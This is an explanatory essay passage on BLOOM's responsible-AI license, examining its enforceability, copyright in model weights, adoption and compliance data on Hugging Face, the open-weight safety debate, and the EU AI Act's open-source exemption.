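The lawyer Kate Downing stated a broader objection in the title of a 2023 essay, *AI Licensing Can't Balance Open with Responsible*. The two aims do conflict under the Open Source Definition, a long-standing standard for software licenses, which does not allow discrimination against fields of endeavor. BigCode accepts that its license is therefore not open source. Contractor and colleagues also acknowledge the practical problem that nobody can add behavioral restrictions to code released under version 3 of the GPL, because that license forbids further restrictions.

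Jernite and colleagues do not think openness and responsibility are opposed. McDuff and colleagues write that developers who lack the means to write their own legal terms often have to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it at all. A ready-made RAIL helps those who would otherwise keep a model private. BLOOM's makers had promised an open release in their charter, so without a RAIL they would more likely have used a license with fewer restrictions than kept the model private.

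### Who could enforce the restrictions

The license identifies the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", a group of volunteers that never became a legal entity. Its definition of "licensor" also covers copyright owners and those distributing the model, which might include Hugging Face. The license does not specify which country's law applies.

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, another lawyer, Kyle Mitchell, examined the passing-on clauses in OpenRAIL-M, whose wording matches BLOOM's license. He imagined a company improving a BigScience model and someone using the improved version to harass him online. He could not tell from the text whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company would have to. Distributors must make the restrictions enforceable, but Mitchell found no clear duty to enforce them. In the example above, if the firm discovered that the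 asylum office was ignoring its contract and did nothing, it would be unclear whether the firm had broken the license.

Mitchell thinks a stronger license could require distributors to enforce the terms and report suspected violations, and could let victims sue. The RAIL Initiative instead leaves enforcement to the licensor's discretion and argues that the restrictions deter misuse because legal action is always possible. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat can deter people whom a licensor can find and hold to account. Contractor and colleagues expect companies to police themselves, because corporate lawyers review software licenses before deployment.

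By this reasoning, the license should affect established companies most and anonymous abusers least. The drafters admit that, for openly released models, the mere presence of restrictions "might not be enough" to prevent misuse.

### Whether copyright protects the weights

A copyright owner can sue people who exceed a license because, without it, they would have no right to copy the work. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, nobody can sue on that basis. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that the weights are probably not protected by copyright under US law.

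Model weights may not qualify for US copyright, which requires a human author. Developers choose the data and training method, but an automated process sets the billions of weights. Weights may also be purely functional, like a method of operation, which copyright does not protect. A developer might claim the training data as a creative compilation, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that this protection would extend to the model. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can easily replace that software.

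The license might still bind people as a contract, if they agreed to it. But users often repost open models with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy may never have agreed to the license. The same problem weakens BigScience's wide definition of derivatives, because a developer who finds BLOOM's output on a public website and trains a model on it has made no agreement with BigScience.

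Even a valid contract could fail in a US court, because federal copyright law can override state contract claims that would create a right resembling copyright where none exists. *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, an influential 1996 appeals court decision, largely protected contracts from this argument, but Henderson and Lemley report that some courts have recently moved the other way. Henderson and Lemley focus on the United States but cite scholars who have similar doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian and EU law.

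In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) find no settled precedent on whether copyright protects model weights, and think it unlikely that it does. They add that developers who publish weights often have no practical way to monitor their use. They still favor putting use restrictions in the license. Some developers instead publish a separate usage policy alongside an ordinary open-source license, whose broad permissions can override the policy. BigScience avoided that conflict for BLOOM's weights by including the restrictions in the license itself.

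Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms by late 2024, although Stable Diffusion offered a clear test. People used it to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its license terms would prohibit. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open image models, but the suit relied on California's business law rather than any model's license. In 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting unauthorized copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests. In May 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* still described behavioral-use clauses as untested in court.

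Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends, more mildly, that RAILs complement public oversight rather than replace it. EU legislation now covers part of BLOOM's list of forbidden uses. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain forms of social scoring and the exploitation of vulnerable groups, regardless of the model's license.

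## How widely such licenses are used and obeyed, and the dispute over open release

Licenses with behavioral-use clauses spread quickly after BLOOM's release, mostly through image generators. McDuff and colleagues counted the models that used them on Hugging Face's hub, where developers can label each model with a license. In September 2022, 209 models had a RAIL, about 1% of those with any license. By January 2024, the number had reached 41,700, or 24.0% of 174,163 licensed models. Only the Apache license, at 38.1%, was more common.

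Text-to-image models made up the largest group under RAILs, because of Stable Diffusion. The restrictions in Stable Diffusion's license carry over to modified versions, so many developers probably inherited a RAIL rather than chose one. RAILs were less prominent when measured by downloads, ranking fourth behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses.

### Changes in share since 2024

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* covers 1.7 million models on the hub in May 2025 and reports that 12.1% had RAILs and 61.5% had open-source licenses. These must be shares of the almost 650,000 models that had a license, since 61.5% of 1.7 million is more than a million. That would mean about 79,000 models had a RAIL. The number of models with RAILs had nearly doubled in 16 months, while their share had halved.

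The two studies may not have counted the same licenses. McDuff and colleagues listed Meta's Llama 2 license separately from RAILs, whereas the 2025 paper states that it treats all licenses with behavioral-use clauses as RAILs. That broader definition should have raised its figure. Yet a month earlier, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a share of 19.0% for licenses written specifically for machine learning, a category that includes OpenRAIL and Llama's license. The 12.1% most likely covers only labels with "RAIL" in the name.

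If so, the share of RAILs in the narrow sense fell from 24.0% to 12.1%. Adding the Llama 2 models to the 2024 count gives a much smaller fall, from 26.0% to 19.0%, so the size of the fall depends on how RAILs are defined.

| Date | Models counted | Licenses or policies counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (McDuff and colleagues) | 174,163 with a license | RAILs | 24.0% |
| April 2025 (Jewitt and colleagues) | 605,367 with a license label | Machine-learning licenses | 19.0% |
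| May 2025 (*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*) | Almost 650,000 with a license | RAILs, probably by name only | 12.1% |
| January 2026 (Chae and colleagues) | The 500 most downloaded | Any license or stated policy with use rules | 21.2% |

The 2026 figure cannot be compared directly with the earlier trend because it covers only popular models and includes some with no license. Of the 500 models, 61.4% had permissive licenses, which allow almost any use as long as people keep the required notices. Another 17.8% had custom licenses with use rules, such as RAILs and the Llama and DeepSeek licenses. Google's Gemma models, 3.4% of the total, had a separate use policy. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the total, but Chae and colleagues did not count Alibaba's usage policy for them because neither the model cards nor the license terms refer to it.

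### Developers who changed their licenses

DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions but put its later R1 model under the MIT license, which has none. It also published smaller models trained to imitate R1. These remain subject to the licenses of the models DeepSeek built them on, so users can't determine which rules apply from the MIT label alone.

Other developers have both added and removed use restrictions. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, Stable Diffusion went from a license with use restrictions to an open-source license and back. The Allen Institute for AI removed the use restrictions from its training dataset Dolma, which allowed it to release its OLMo language models under Apache 2.0. The paper links such changes to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court.

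Demand for restrictions still exists. PEReN, a French government center for digital regulation, prefers highly open models whose licenses rule out unethical use. Over 14 months, people created 308 licenses with an online tool that lets developers choose their own clauses. The most common type allows only research, which is stricter than BLOOM's license.

### Whether applications keep the restrictions

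In their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues also examined whether programs that use these models follow the models' licenses. They took 9,112 popular models, searched GitHub for Python programs that mention them, and checked that the programs load the models. They compared the licenses of model and program in 362,424 pairs and judged that the program's license violated the model's license in 35.5% of them. In 84.9% of these conflicts, a permissive license had replaced a machine-learning license. Only 0.4% of the programs that used models with machine-learning licenses kept a license of that kind.

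The 35.5% rate depends heavily on how one reads the licenses. It drops to 3.2% under the EU's license compatibility table and to 1.1% under a table from an earlier study, but neither table handles use restrictions well. Jewitt and colleagues apply a rule that an application must include the model's restrictions even if its own code has a different license.

That reading of a RAIL is fair when someone redistributes the model, but a program that loads a model by name usually does not contain the weights. Whoever runs it downloads them from Hugging Face, where the original license applies. BLOOM's license covers the weights and not other people's code, so a programmer could probably release such a program under an MIT license without violating BLOOM's. The audit is good evidence that users of these applications rarely see the restrictions, but it probably overstates how many developers broke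 a license.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Applications kept the model's machine-learning license label in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of 321 applications with a known license that used StarCoder, BigCode's model for writing code, 314 had dropped the label. The later study included only models that name their training data, about 7% of those on the hub, so the rise from the earlier study's 0.4% is not evidence of better compliance.

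Developers also neglect conditions that are much easier to meet. A permissive license typically requires people to include its text and keep the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of the permissively labeled models it examined lacked the license text. Even when a model had both the text and a notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. Developers therefore probably drop RAIL terms more out of carelessness than because they object to the restrictions.

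### Missing terms and forbidden uses

A model's license label does not show how people use the model. Developers who leave out the license terms may be doing no harm, as when a student forgets to include them with a poetry generator built on BLOOM. A company could also copy all 13 restrictions into its contracts and still break them by using BLOOM to screen asylum applications. Missing terms still matter, because people have little reason to follow rules they never see.

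Nobody has yet measured how often people use these models in forbidden ways. Software can scan public license files, but much of the use happens on private machines, and text generated by BLOOM carries no mark of its origin. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* explains that code scanners can find a model inside a program but may not detect how the program uses it. It suggests public complaint channels, watermarks in a model's output, and "fingerprints" that identify copied models. Small developers would struggle to do this monitoring themselves.

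Even a complete count of violations would not show whether the license prevents any. Researchers would need to compare the misuse of similar models with and without restrictions. Chae and colleagues propose such studies but expect cause and effect to be hard to establish. They also want hosting sites to do more, for example by having users acknowledge safety information before a download and by removing models that people repeatedly misuse.

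### The case for releasing weights

BigScience wanted people outside large companies to be able to study, use and shape language models. McDuff and colleagues argue more generally that openness lets others verify results, test and audit a system, and build on it, which spreads control over the technology. Access through an API allows some testing, but the company can change or withdraw the model at any time. Researchers with the weights can examine the model's internal workings and repeat an experiment on the same version years later.

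The weights are also useful to speakers of neglected languages. BLOOM was poor at Yoruba, but a Nigerian university could train it further on Yoruba text without asking anyone's permission. A company selling access to a closed model has less reason to do this work if it expects few paying customers.

The weakness in the case for open release is that people may be allowed to use a model but lack the means to do so. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that an openly licensed system can remain out of reach because the data, computers and expertise are concentrated elsewhere. BLOOM's 176 billion parameters, for example, take up 352 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so holding them in memory requires at least five GPUs with 80 gigabytes apiece. The smallest version, with 560 million parameters, needs only about 1.1 gigabytes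 but is much less capable.

Open release therefore helps universities and companies more than individuals with ordinary computers. It still widens access considerably, since one well-equipped institution can adapt a model and share the result. Distribution also remains concentrated, because most of these developers rely on Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy.

### The safety objection

A developer cannot recall published weights. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after release, the developer can correct the next version but not the copies people already have. Users can also remove safeguards. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can adjust them again to undo that training. A company that keeps its weights private can block an abusive customer or change the model for everyone at once.

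In 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that open release would become more dangerous as models improved. According to Kazeeva's summary in *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (2026), they reasoned that publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, but they expected highly capable models to shift the balance toward attackers. They called for government oversight, backed by measures such as liability law and licensing requirements.

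Kazeeva also reports a reply from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which compared the debate with earlier ones about publishing security tools. Security experts generally concluded that the tools helped defenders more than they helped attackers, who could often get them anyway. The agency also thinks that models with public training data can be safer than closed ones, because outsiders can look for weaknesses. Among other measures against deliberate misuse, it would discourage developers from training models in particular dangerous skills.

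This reply is convincing when a model adds little to what attackers already have, but weaker when the model offers a new ability, especially if the harm has no quick remedy. Defenders can often patch a software flaw within days, but they have no similarly quick way to protect people from a new pathogen. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a particular model adds to existing dangers and how fast defenders can respond.

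Assessments from 2026 describe the risk of misuse but do not measure it. Chae and colleagues write that open weights can improve transparency and innovation but also expose the public to misuse that developers cannot control, including by non-state groups. The Asian Development Bank warns in another foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that requiring full openness of training data and weights could create risks of misuse. Chae and colleagues also found that developers provided some safety information for about three-quarters of the 500 most popular models, but it was often a general warning with no account of what anyone had tested.

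BLOOM's history cannot settle the dispute over open release. Its weak results in programming and comprehension suggest that it offered little help to a capable attacker. Even if nobody ever misused it, that would be weak evidence about the far more capable open-weight models of 2026. It also would not prove that the license worked, because people have little reason to misuse a weak model.

### The open-source objection

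Supporters of open source object to BLOOM's license because it restricts how people may use the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, adopted a separate definition for AI in October 2024. The definition requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Developers must also provide the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The organization wants to stop companies from calling models "open source" when their licenses restrict users.

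While drafting the definition, the Open Source Initiative had volunteers review 13 AI systems. They concluded that BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would pass if their developers changed the licenses. EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo were among those that passed, while Llama 2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components.

This result is favorable for BLOOM but not fully independent, because one of BLOOM's two reviewers, Danish Contractor, had worked on its release. Many volunteers could not find enough documentation to finish their reviews of other systems. The definition is also disputed, because some critics think a system should count as open source only if its training data is public. BLOOM would fail that stricter test under any license, since BigScience could redistribute fewer than half the components of ROOTS.

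In the forum discussion *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, a policy worker at the Open Source Initiative argues that licenses need not repeat restrictions already in law. Bruce Perens, who created the original Open Source Definition, made a similar point about software, saying that a crime remains a crime whether or not the license mentions it. The policy worker accepts use policies for AI that a company runs as a service but considers them unenforceable in practice when people run a model themselves.

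McDuff and colleagues reply that legislation is slow and that general laws cannot easily account for the flaws of a particular model. A translation system that makes many mistakes may be fine for entertainment but dangerous for medical documents. This is a good defense of BLOOM's ban on medical advice, but not of the clause against breaking the law, which adds little beyond a possible legal claim for the licensor.

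### The EU's open-source exemption

Whether a license counts as open source has legal consequences under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of qualifying open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare documentation for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. All qualifying developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

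Guidelines published in July by the European Commission (2025) explain which licenses qualify. People must be able to obtain, use, modify and distribute the model without paying. A license fails if it allows only research or requires an additional license above a certain number of users.

The guidelines are less clear about behavioral-use clauses. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use except those that ensure attribution and distribution under the same or comparable terms. Another accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. The section on licenses does not mention RAILs by name.

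BLOOM's bans on discrimination and on exploiting vulnerable groups seem to meet these conditions. The broad bans on disparaging others and on giving medical advice are harder to justify as proportionate. The guidelines do not specify whether one excessive clause would disqualify the whole license, so a developer who uses a RAIL cannot be certain of the exemption. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

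Kazeeva doubts that the exemption is worth much. A developer who meets the Open Source Initiative's definition already publishes nearly all the information that the exemption makes optional. The exemption mainly benefits developers outside the EU, who do not have to appoint a representative.

Developers of models that the EU AI Act classes as a systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, whatever the license and even if they publish the weights. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. BLOOM's training used about 3.9 × 10²³, roughly one twenty-sixth of that threshold, by the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token.

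The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, but developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If BLOOM comes under these rules, regulators would first have to decide who its provider is, because BigScience never became a legal entity.
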